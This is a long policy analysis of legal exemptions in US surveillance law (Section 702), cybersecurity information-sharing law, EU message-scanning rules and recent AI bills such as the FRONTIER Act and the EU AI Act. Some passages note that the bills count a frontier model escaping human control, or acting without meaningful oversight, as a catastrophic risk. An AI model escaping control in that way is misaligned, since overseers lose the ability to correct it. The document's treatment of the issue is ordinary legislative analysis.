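In the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), staff found that the reforms seemed to be deterring unnecessary searches, but that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment for mistakes might be deterring useful ones. The board had only one member by then and never voted on the report, and Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes doubts about the board's independence. The concern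 about useful searches is still plausible, because an analyst is unlikely to get into trouble for skipping one.

### Exceptions to a warrant rule

The 2024 act left the FBI to decide when to search Americans' data. Critics wanted a judge to decide, though most of their proposals had exceptions for urgent or protective searches. In 2023 the oversight board recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval, and the House Judiciary Committee passed a stricter bill, the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act.

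| | Oversight board, 2023 | House committee bill, 2023 | Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the search | The surveillance court | A judge, on probable cause | An FBI supervisor or lawyer |
| Emergencies | Exempt | Exempt if a threat of death or serious injury is imminent and there is no time to ask | Exempt if the search could help reduce a threat to life or of serious injury |
| The person consents | Exempt | Exempt | No general exemption |
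| Cyberattacks | No separate exemption | Exempt if the search term is a known malware signature | No separate exemption |

A malware signature is a distinctive pattern, such as a stretch of code, that identifies a malicious program. The bill would have let the FBI search for the signature to find out who had received the program, but only to prevent or reduce the harm, and without reading anything else. This is careful drafting because it limits what officials can do with the results instead of relying only on their motives.

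It would not have covered the large searches of 2021, however, if the FBI was searching for the possible victims' own identifiers, as officials' accounts suggest. Hackers may also discuss a victim without sending any malware. The FBI would have needed consent or an emergency for those searches. It could hardly have asked for consent separately for each of 1.9 million search terms, though one company can account for thousands of terms and could agree to all of them in advance. An attack on a power grid might qualify as an emergency because it could pose an imminent threat to life, but the theft of a company's designs would not.

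In April 2024 a warrant amendment with similar exceptions failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212. Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee offered a compromise that year that would have let officials search without a warrant but required a court order to read any American's messages the search found. That would suit victim searches better, since the FBI could check a long list of companies and go to court only about the matches.

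### Does the Constitution require a warrant?

Critics argue that these searches get around the Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches. The government would have needed a court order to read the Chicago cousin's email directly. It got the email only because the other person was a foreigner abroad, and then found it by searching for the cousin's name.

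Defenders reply that the government already has the message lawfully. *Section 702*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares reading it to reading a suspect's tax returns, which investigators can do without a warrant because the government already has them. The comparison is weak because taxpayers send their returns to the government themselves, whereas the cousin did not know the government was getting a copy of the message.

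Courts disagree about whether an FBI search of this data is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. CSIS counts four rulings in which the surveillance court held that it is not. A federal appeals court suggested the opposite in 2019. In February 2025 a trial judge in the same case ruled that the government needs a warrant to search the data for an American unless an established exception applies, and found that the foreign-intelligence exception did not. The judge still let prosecutors use the evidence because agents had reasonably believed their searches were lawful. The trial judge's ruling carries less authority than an appeals court's, but it came from a contested case, while the surveillance court usually hears mainly from the government.

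One practical argument against requiring a warrant is timing. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that agents usually search for an American's data early in an investigation, before they can show probable cause. Warrants would also mean a lot of work for the surveillance court, which issues a few hundred individual orders a year. The FBI used 7,413 search terms in 2025, about 20 times that number, though one application could cover many terms.

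Section 702 contributed to 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025, a figure its supporters often cite. The figure is good evidence that collecting foreigners' messages is useful, but it shows little about the value of searches for Americans. Sharon Bradford Franklin, who chaired the oversight board in 2023, noted that the government had trouble giving examples in which those searches mattered. The most convincing examples involved victims, and the board's report said the FBI could likely have shown probable cause in those cases or relied on consent or an emergency. The 2026 staff report says that searches for Americans have since helped avert several threats to life and infrastructure, but the public summary gives no details.

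A warrant rule seems most justified for the 3,934 terms that concerned people under investigation. These people have the most to lose from a search, and since the FBI has already opened a case, it should often have some evidence to show a judge. Victims have less to fear from a search and more reason to consent to it. But officials shouldn't be able to avoid the rule just by calling a search protective, as the donor search shows. An exemption for victims would be safer if the FBI could use the results only to warn and protect them, and needed a judge's approval before using the results against them.

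### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has generally used renewals of Section 702 to amend it. The 2024 act set the next expiry for April 20, 2026, which lawmakers postponed to June 12. *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a last attempt at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Section 702 expired on June 12 for the first time since 2008.

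Collection continued after Section 702 expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force last until their own expiry dates, and that lawmakers say the surveillance court approved a new one-year certification in March. Companies must still hand over data and are still legally protected when they do. The court can enforce the orders, as it did in 2008 after the temporary 2007 law expired. The 2024 limits on searches should also still apply, because the expired provisions continue to govern those orders.

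The sunset therefore put less pressure on the government than one would expect from the date. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027, nine months after the law expired. After that, the agencies would generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could not simply transfer their 349,823 targets to that system, because Section 702 allows them to target a foreigner who merely has useful information. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Presidents used executive orders in much the same way to keep export controls in force for 17 years after the statute lapsed.

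In November the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore the section. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to restore it before January, when a new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers. Congress could do so through the annual defense bill, which lawmakers treat as essential to pass. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) argues that the next Congress would be more likely to reform the program. More than 25 civil-society groups have asked lawmakers to keep the program out of the defense bill and to require a court order for searches. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms.

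By mid-November, negotiators had not settled whether to put Section 702 in the defense bill, with or without a warrant rule. Congress still had not restored Section 702 by December 4, when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) appeared.

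## Private monitoring and data sharing for security

To catch intruders, a company has to inspect the traffic on its network, much of which is private messages. Under the federal Wiretap Act, intercepting the contents of those messages in transit can bring up to five years in prison, and the people affected can sue. A security motive alone is not a defense, so network owners rely on specific exceptions. The broadest is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it again.

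### The older exceptions

An intrusion-detection system copies passing traffic and compares it with known signs of attack. It may pick up an employee's email to a doctor and the doctor's reply. Employees can consent to monitoring when they log in, and federal law generally requires only one party's consent. But some states, such as California, require everyone's consent, and a company can't get consent from an outside sender before their first message arrives.

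The Wiretap Act's provider exception lets staff of a communications provider intercept messages in the normal course of their work if this is a necessary part of protecting the provider's "rights or property". For example, a phone company can listen for fraud on its lines, but one that serves the public can't monitor calls at random except to check quality. Because the exception is for protecting the provider's own property, it helps less when an internet company sees criminals attacking one of its customers.

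A federal court in Chicago set another limit in *McClelland v. McGrath* (1998). Police investigating a kidnapping had asked the phone company Cellular One for help with calls from a cloned phone. The judge held that officers could not ask a company to intercept calls without following the act's rules on court orders, even if the company could have intercepted them on its own initiative. Otherwise, police could avoid getting a court order by relying on the company's exception.

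This left hacked companies in an awkward position, because they could watch an intruder themselves but could not simply invite the FBI to do it. The Justice Department compared them to burglary victims who weren't allowed to call the police into their own homes. In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act let investigators intercept a computer trespasser's messages without a court order if:

- the computer's owner or operator authorizes it
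- the investigators are conducting a lawful investigation
- they have reasonable grounds to believe the messages are relevant to it
- they collect only messages to or from the trespasser

A person doesn't count as a trespasser if the owner knows they have a contract for access. An internet provider therefore can't give a subscriber's messages to the FBI just because the subscriber broke its terms of service.

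### What the 2015 act permits

These exceptions did little for companies that wanted to warn each other. Lawyers worried that sharing data about an attack could break privacy law, look like collusion between competitors, or give regulators evidence against the company that shared it. The 2015 act addressed these worries together by permitting three activities "notwithstanding any other provision of law" (U.S. Code, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*).

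| Activity | Main limits | Protection from lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The company's own systems, or someone else's with written consent | Yes |
| Operating defensive measures | The same, and no serious harm to other people's systems | None stated |
| Sharing or receiving threat data | The company must remove certain personal information | Yes |

All three require a "cybersecurity purpose", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) describes as protecting a system or the information on it from a threat or vulnerability. Threat data includes "indicators", such as the address of a malicious server or a description of how an attack works.

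The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists protective actions among the activities shielded from liability. But the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), the section that requires courts to dismiss lawsuits, covers only monitoring and sharing. The act permits a company to block traffic to defend itself, but does not guarantee that a court will dismiss a suit from a customer who is accidentally cut off.

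Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it, or use software to check it, for personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. It has to remove only what it knows at the time to be personal. This duty is fairly weak, because a company that checks carelessly will find less personal information and so be required to remove less.

### A bank and the attacker's server

Suppose a bank's monitoring system detects that an employee's computer is contacting an unfamiliar server every ten minutes. The security team finds malware that arrived in an email containing a customer's account details.

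The bank can inspect the traffic and block the server's address, since both happen on its own network. It can also send other banks and the government the server's address, the email's sender and a digital fingerprint of the malware. It should remove the customer's account details, because recipients can recognize the attack without them.

Suppose a bank's security team finds the bank's stolen files on an outside server and wants to disable it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 doesn't permit this, because its definition of a "defensive measure" excludes anything that destroys, disables or substantially harms a system the bank doesn't own, or that gives unauthorized access to one. Logging in to delete the files would also be unauthorized access, so the bank would risk prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act either way.

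Attackers often work from hijacked computers, so a server used to attack a bank might belong to a dentist's office. If the dentist agrees, the bank can act on the server. Otherwise, the bank can go to the police or seek a court order, as Microsoft and Fortra did against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike.

This is one of the better limits in these laws because it depends on who owns the machine and what the measure does to it, which the bank can usually find out in advance. A good motive doesn't override the limit. Some cases are still doubtful. A decoy file that reports a thief's location when opened may do no substantial harm, but lawyers could argue about whether it gives the bank unauthorized access to the thief's computer.

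### What the government can do with the data

The act's limits on government use are looser (U.S. Code, 2024). Federal agencies can use the data companies send them for cybersecurity purposes, but also to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children from serious threats, and to prosecute identity fraud, hacking, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. They don't need a judge's approval for any of these uses. Regulators can't use the data to punish a company's lawful activities, though they can use it to inform new cybersecurity rules.

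Critics focused on this part of the act in 2015. Senator Ron Wyden warned that information-sharing legislation without adequate privacy protections would be "a surveillance bill by another name". After a company shares data to stop malware, an agency can use the same data in an unrelated investigation.

The Congressional Research Service says that recent reviews by inspectors general have not found anyone sharing personal information in violation of the act, so official audits haven't borne out the worst predictions. This is reassuring about the data that reached federal agencies, but much less so about what companies collect on their own networks or send each other, which those inspectors don't routinely examine. Finding no violations also doesn't answer critics who thought the rules themselves allowed too much.

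The audits did find that few organizations used Automated Indicator Sharing, the Department of Homeland Security system that sends indicators directly from machine to machine. Participation grew in 2019 and 2020, but the department's inspector general found limited progress on the quality of the information (DHS OIG, 2022). The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, The Record reported. According to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, the number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period, partly because one federal partner stopped contributing.

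Most of the indicators in the system come from government agencies. The system mainly sent technical data out of the government, in declining volume, rather than bringing in the large amounts of private data that critics had expected. Companies can still share through industry groups or by other means, so the decline doesn't show that sharing as a whole fell, but it suggests that legal protection wasn't enough to make the official system attractive. In 2022 Congress passed a separate law requiring certain organizations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments.

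### Expiry and short extensions

Congress gave the 2015 act a ten-year life, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, warned that companies had lost protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims, public-records requests and regulators. Three extensions followed:

| Extension | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| November 12, 2025, after a six-week lapse | January 30, 2026 |
| February 3, 2026, after a lapse of a few days | September 30, 2026 |
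| September 2026, in a stopgap funding bill | December 11, 2026 |

The February extension was retroactive, according to Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. This protects a company that shared data during the first lapse, but its lawyers couldn't have known in October 2025 that Congress would do this.

The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul will support one only if Congress also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul's complaint is largely about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the initials CISA with the act. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the two.

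The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). On November 1, 35 business groups asked negotiators to keep the House's provision. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit flaws so fast that defenders need to share information more quickly.

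Another proposal is in Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill that mostly concerns AI regulation. It would extend the 2015 act to 2035 and make several changes:

- Companies could use AI built or deployed strictly for cybersecurity to carry out the activities the act permits, including removing personal information.
- Indicators would expressly include vulnerabilities in AI and other critical technologies.
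- Federal agencies could use shared data to alert other agencies quickly to threats against their systems.
- Officials would have to explain the act to small and rural operators of critical infrastructure.

The draft also expands the definition of "information system" to cover devices such as home routers, which attackers often hijack. This would make it clearer that defenders may protect their own devices but may not disable other people's. In July, Bullock (2026) noted in *Congress Should Do Something* that the bill was a discussion draft meant to attract comments and might not pass soon.

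### The European exemption for scanning messages

The European Union has used temporary exemptions for a more intrusive kind of monitoring. In December 2020, its ePrivacy rules, which protect the confidentiality of communications, began to cover webmail and messaging apps. Providers that had been voluntarily scanning messages for child sexual abuse material no longer had a clear legal basis for doing so. Facebook stopped scanning in Europe, while Google and Microsoft continued. Reports of such material linked to the EU fell by more than half in the following months, according to the American center that collects them. The drop left police with fewer leads, but it did not necessarily mean that there was less abuse.

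In July 2021 the EU adopted a three-year exemption for this scanning. Providers had to use the least intrusive technology available, assess its effect on privacy, keep error rates low, publish yearly figures and give users a way to complain. They could not scan voice calls. If software flagged a suspected attempt to groom a child, a person had to check it before the provider reported it to the authorities.

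In December 2023 the European Commission said that the data from companies and governments were too incomplete and inconsistent to support a firm conclusion about whether the scanning was proportionate. When lawmakers extended the exemption to April 3, 2026, they provided for a standard reporting form.

The exemption then expired because the European Parliament and the member states' governments could not agree on the next extension in time. According to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*, Parliament had rejected a version without judicial review, but later accepted that courts could not easily oversee voluntary scanning and asked instead to exclude encrypted services. In July 2026 the EU restored the exemption until April 8, 2028 (Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual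 abuse*). The restored exemption does not cover encrypted messaging (CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers*, 2026).

The exclusion probably prevents little detection now, since a provider can't read properly encrypted messages on its servers. It mainly keeps the exemption from covering software that scans messages on a user's phone before they are encrypted.

### What the expiry dates achieved

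The European deadlines produced some useful review. The Commission had to assess the exemption before lawmakers renewed it, and when its data proved inadequate, lawmakers changed the reporting rules. In the United States, inspectors general had to report on the 2015 act every two years, regardless of when it expired. The act's expiration date prompted proposals to update its definitions, and a House committee unanimously approved a revised version in 2025, but Congress has enacted only extensions.

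Both deadlines gave opponents leverage. The European Parliament used it to change the scanning exemption itself. Senator Paul has used it to seek limits on contacts between officials and social media companies, a subject the 2015 act doesn't govern. Those limits may be worth having, but it is odd to pursue them by withholding protection from a bank that reports malware.

The American lapses seem to have caused less disruption than people feared. The Congressional Research Service had warned that the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse" without the act. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat data, told Roll Call in October 2026 that sharing had not changed much, though uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. The alliance's members had already built their systems and relationships, so they were the least likely to stop. The lapses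 were also short, and companies could still rely on the older wiretap exceptions to protect their own networks. A European provider without the scanning exemption had far fewer legal alternatives, which probably explains why the interruption that began in 2020 had such a visible effect.

Repeated short extensions are the worst option, because a few months is too little time to gather new evidence but enough to make lawyers cautious. The 2001 exception for computer trespassers was also set to expire, originally at the end of 2005. Congress extended it briefly a few times, then made it permanent in March 2006.

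## Exemptions written into AI laws and bills

Few exemptions in AI law have a track record yet. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, and the American state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, are newer. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has not enacted one, but its members have written several bills.

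| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties starting in stages |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee since July 2026, with a revised version in December |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
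| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from December |

Many American exemptions are easy to miss because they are in the definitions. A bill can exempt a whole activity by excluding it from the definition of "catastrophic risk" or of "deploying" a model.

### Military and intelligence uses

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" is the main limit. According to the Act's recitals (its introductory notes), if the police use a military system, even temporarily, that use comes under the Act. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian work must also comply.

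The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026, and it went to committee as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

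That clause comes almost word for word from California's SB 53. New York legislators first passed a version of the RAISE Act with different definitions and an exemption for colleges doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law.

An exemption for federal agencies in a state law changes little, because states have little power to regulate those agencies anyway. Congress does have that power, so the same exemption in a federal bill excludes much more from regulation.

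If the Pentagon used a frontier model to write malware for a lawful operation abroad, the model's developer would not have to count the danger of the malware spreading to hospitals as a catastrophic risk in its safety plan. The Commerce Secretary also could not issue an emergency order over that danger, because such an order requires an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, these orders are the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

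The developer would still have to report theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or loss of control over the model, since the bill counts both as safety incidents whether or not they involve a catastrophic risk. Because the clause exempts an activity rather than a model, the developer would also have to assess the same model's risks when selling it to a bank.

The weak point is the word "lawful", because government lawyers would often decide in secret what is lawful, as they did when they approved the CIA's model of a germ bomb. The bill also doesn't specify, as the EU's text does, whether a contractor's work counts as government activity.

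### Live face recognition by police

Since February 2025, the EU has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, for example by running street-camera footage through face recognition as people walk past. The ban has exceptions for three purposes:

- finding victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
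- locating a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police who want to use an exception go through several steps:

1. Their country must have passed a law allowing it. Governments can allow fewer uses than the EU does, or none.
2. The police assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency they can register it later.
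3. A judge or an independent authority approves each use. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the application fails, they have to stop immediately and delete the data and results.
4. The police notify two regulators of each use.

This exemption is much tighter than the one for national security, because someone outside the police checks each case against a fixed list of purposes. Police can use the system only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for. This protects people from being identified at random, though the cameras still scan everyone who passes. Police also can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, because the Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays. Looser rules apply to searches of older footage.

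The two exemptions overlap. Under the AI Act, a police force scanning a crowd for a terrorist needs these approvals, but an intelligence agency looking for the same person exclusively for national security does not. A government could therefore have a motive to give the job to its intelligence agency, though national law may still restrain the agency.

### Research and testing

The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

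Regulators can more easily check whether the second exclusion applies, because it depends on the model's stage of development rather than on anyone's motives. But unlike the exemption for hospitals that identify dangerous germs, it has no time limit, so an AI developer can stay in the testing stage for as long as it likes.

American drafters create a similar exemption through the definition of "deploy". Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a report on a model's abilities and risks before or when deploying it. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate it. California's law has the same exception. Without this exception, a company would have to publish its risk report before outside testers could help it discover the risks.

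The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan excluded access "for the development or assessment of such model". The July wording is more practical because a tester can do some other work with the model without the test counting as a deployment. It is also easier to interpret too broadly, because the definition doesn't limit the number of testers or the length of the test. A company could give a thousand businesses early access for months, let them use the model in their ordinary work, and call it an evaluation because they send back comments.

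Britain has considered a narrower kind of testing exemption. Making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime there, so a developer risks committing a crime by testing whether its model will produce them. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize particular AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests.

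Choosing the testers in advance makes sense here because a model that fails a test produces the images the law prohibits, and almost anyone caught with such images could claim to have been testing a model. But an independent researcher without official approval would get no protection. For most other AI testing, where the output is less dangerous to hold, such a strict system would exclude too many useful people.

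### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a company finishes training a very large model in January and labels it "research only". Until September, its staff use the model to write code for the company's products, run its servers and help design the next model. No outsider gets access.

| Law or bill | Does keeping the model inside release the company? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Possibly, from many duties |
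| California's SB 53 | Only from the public report due at deployment. A large developer still sends the state summaries of its assessments of internal risks, normally every three months. |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Only from the public report due at deployment. A large developer's safety plan must cover internal use, and it must report catastrophic risks from that use. |
| MONITOR Act | Probably from the approval requirement, which applies before release |
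| SAFE AI Act | No. Government evaluators would test the model before internal deployment. |

The last two rows follow the description in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

The EU's answer is the hardest to work out. The exclusion for scientific research probably doesn't apply, since writing product code is not research. The exclusion for work before a model reaches the market might still apply. A company's lawyers would stress a recital under which the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A regulator would stress that, under the same recital, models with "systemic risk", the most powerful group, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

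The American bill from July avoids this problem by explicitly covering internal use. It requires a large developer to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and it lets the Commerce Secretary suspend that use in an emergency. These rules apply whatever the company calls the model. This is better drafting, because a model that writes code and controls servers can cause serious harm even if no customer ever uses it.

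The definition of a large developer, however, leaves a gap. A company qualifies only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing isn't "large". It would have to report safety incidents and obey emergency orders, but it would not need a safety plan or have to report on the risks of internal use. A laboratory that uses its models only internally is also the most likely to have no revenue.

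The July bill improved on the June draft, which entirely excluded companies with annual revenue of $50 million or less from its definition of "frontier developer". But officials could only raise the July bill's thresholds, so they could not close the gap themselves. California's threshold has a similar flaw because it depends on annual revenue above $500 million. Replacing "and" with "or" would fix the federal definition, but it would also cover some companies that train one big model and earn most of their money from something else.

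### Public information and expected benefits

The July bill adds two exclusions from catastrophic risk that were not in the June draft. The first covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The second covers information already available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (roughly, a general-purpose AI model).

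The words about foundation models prevent two companies from each excusing a dangerous answer by pointing out that the other's model gives it too. But the main definition may allow the same excuse. It covers help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", and this phrase has no exception for AI models. A developer could therefore argue that anything a free, downloadable model can do is publicly available. California's law avoids the problem because its test is whether the model gave "expert-level assistance".

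The bill would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to have outside reviewers judge whether their precautions are adequate. It defines precautions as adequate if they ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

The 2026 policy on pathogen research weighs the benefits of vaccines in a similar way. For a commercial AI model, the test could be very easy to pass. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A reviewer who simply multiplied the two would get an expected loss of $1 billion, so a model with $5 billion in projected benefits would pass even without further precautions. The definition also doesn't separate benefits to the public from profits to the developer, although the people harmed in a disaster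 may have received neither.

Reviewers could reasonably give more weight to a disaster than this calculation does, and the Commerce Department would set minimum standards for their work. Congress could still ask a harder question, such as whether the developer could get most of the same benefits with less risk.

### Open weights

The EU exempts providers of free, open models with published weights from preparing the technical documents that other providers keep for regulators and supply to companies building on their models. They still need a copyright policy and have to publish a summary of the model's training data.

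To qualify for the exemption from documentation requirements, the provider must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, under a license that lets people modify and share the model. The exemption makes sense because people can examine the model themselves, which partly makes up for the missing documents. American officials reasoned similarly in 1997, when they allowed banks to use strong encryption because banks already kept records.

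The EU AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose AI models from some documentation requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Openness helps researchers inspect such a model, but it doesn't stop criminals from misusing it. Ending the exemption where the danger becomes serious is sensible, although computing power is only a rough measure of danger.

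American export officials issued a more generous rule in January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government later said it was rescinding. It required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but did not control published weights, however powerful the model. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open one, since controlling them would achieve little.

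A company might have needed a license to send its weights to one data center abroad, but it could post them online without one. Each time a developer published a stronger model, the exemption would also have let any company export closed models below that level without a license.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 come closer to separating old releases from new ones. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. If officials have to approve a new release, even quickly, they can consider it while they can still prevent it. The draft doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app.

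The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach to the EU. It lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and its definition of a frontier model has no exception for open ones. This is the soundest of the four approaches for the most powerful models because the review comes before the release, and an emergency order to stop "deployment" would do little once thousands of people had copies.

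An exemption can put a company at a disadvantage. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a voluntary federal program in which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The program reportedly covers only closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national-security risks, and a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that neither term was clearly defined. A company left out of the program avoids the delay but can't show customers that its model passed, and smaller and open-source laboratories worry that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

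### Letting rivals cooperate on defense

Most of these exemptions remove an obstacle for people doing useful work, but a few proposals would actively help defenders. The June draft included a section headed "Support for designated critical open-source software maintainers", for those who maintain free software that many other products depend on. These maintainers are often volunteers, who may lack the tools or time to fix flaws even when the law permits it. The bill Obernolte introduced in July has no such section.

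Another proposal concerns antitrust law, which generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Suppose two AI companies discover that their next models are very good at breaking into hospital networks, and agree to delay release for 60 days while software makers fix the flaws. That is an agreement to restrict supply, however good their reasons.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, would exempt two kinds of cooperation:

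- exchanging information or help about specified AI security risks
- agreeing to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI in order to reduce those risks, after written notice to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)

The specified risks include helping to build weapons, disrupting critical infrastructure, escaping human control, and theft by certain foreign countries. They also include some kinds of "distillation", which means copying a model's abilities by collecting many of its answers.

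The two companies could therefore warn each other about the danger immediately, but would have to notify the government before agreeing on the 60-day wait. If a customer or competitor sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively for security. The amendment defines "exclusively" to allow only an insubstantial amount of other use. A company that receives information also needs internal controls to keep its sales team, for example, from using it.

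This purpose test is stricter than the one in the 2015 law on sharing threat data. Putting the burden of proof on the companies is reasonable, since they know why they made the agreement and can keep records of their reasons. But the amendment has three weaknesses.

The first is in its list of acts that stay illegal, which includes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. The list applies to exchanges of information but not to agreed delays, perhaps because the drafters worried that any joint delay would look like one of the forbidden acts. Agreed delays would still have to meet the requirements of good faith and an exclusive purpose, but they are where competitors have the most to gain from abusing the exemption. A summary of the Senate version, the Office of Sen. Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists the same acts as illegal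 without drawing this distinction.

The companies also can't fully rely on the exemption. It gives no immunity if the Attorney General or the FTC finds that they are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition, and a new administration could reach a different conclusion about an old agreement. The government is already suspicious. When AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

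Finally, the government would have to keep the companies' notices secret from the public, and the amendment sets no maximum length for a delay. Secrecy is sensible when a notice describes an unfixed flaw, but smaller competitors might never learn why several large companies had stopped selling something. A fixed limit on delays would reduce this risk without exposing the flaw, if companies had to give notice again with new evidence once they reached it.

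Supporters say that companies are too cautious under current law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that American developers are not working together to stop Chinese laboratories from copying their models through distillation. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason, but competing companies have other reasons to keep their problems to themselves. A Lawfare article argues more modestly that even the appearance of legal risk can deter a cautious company, and suggests copying the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity data.

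Skeptics can point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began without any special exemption. In the project, a group of companies uses a restricted AI model to find and fix software flaws. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, warned that the group could break antitrust law and should have regulatory oversight so that it doesn't become a front for a cartel. The project is good evidence that some defensive cooperation can happen under current law, but Singh's warning shows why a lawyer might advise against joining.

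The case for exempting the exchange of information is much stronger than the case for exempting joint delays. A warning about a flaw doesn't harm customers and can help every company that receives it, whereas a delay deprives customers of a product and gives the companies time to catch up with each other. A delay may sometimes be justified, but a government official should probably have to approve it, not just be notified. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors about coordinated slowdowns, and one of the positions it offered them was that existing law can already recognize genuine safety cooperation.

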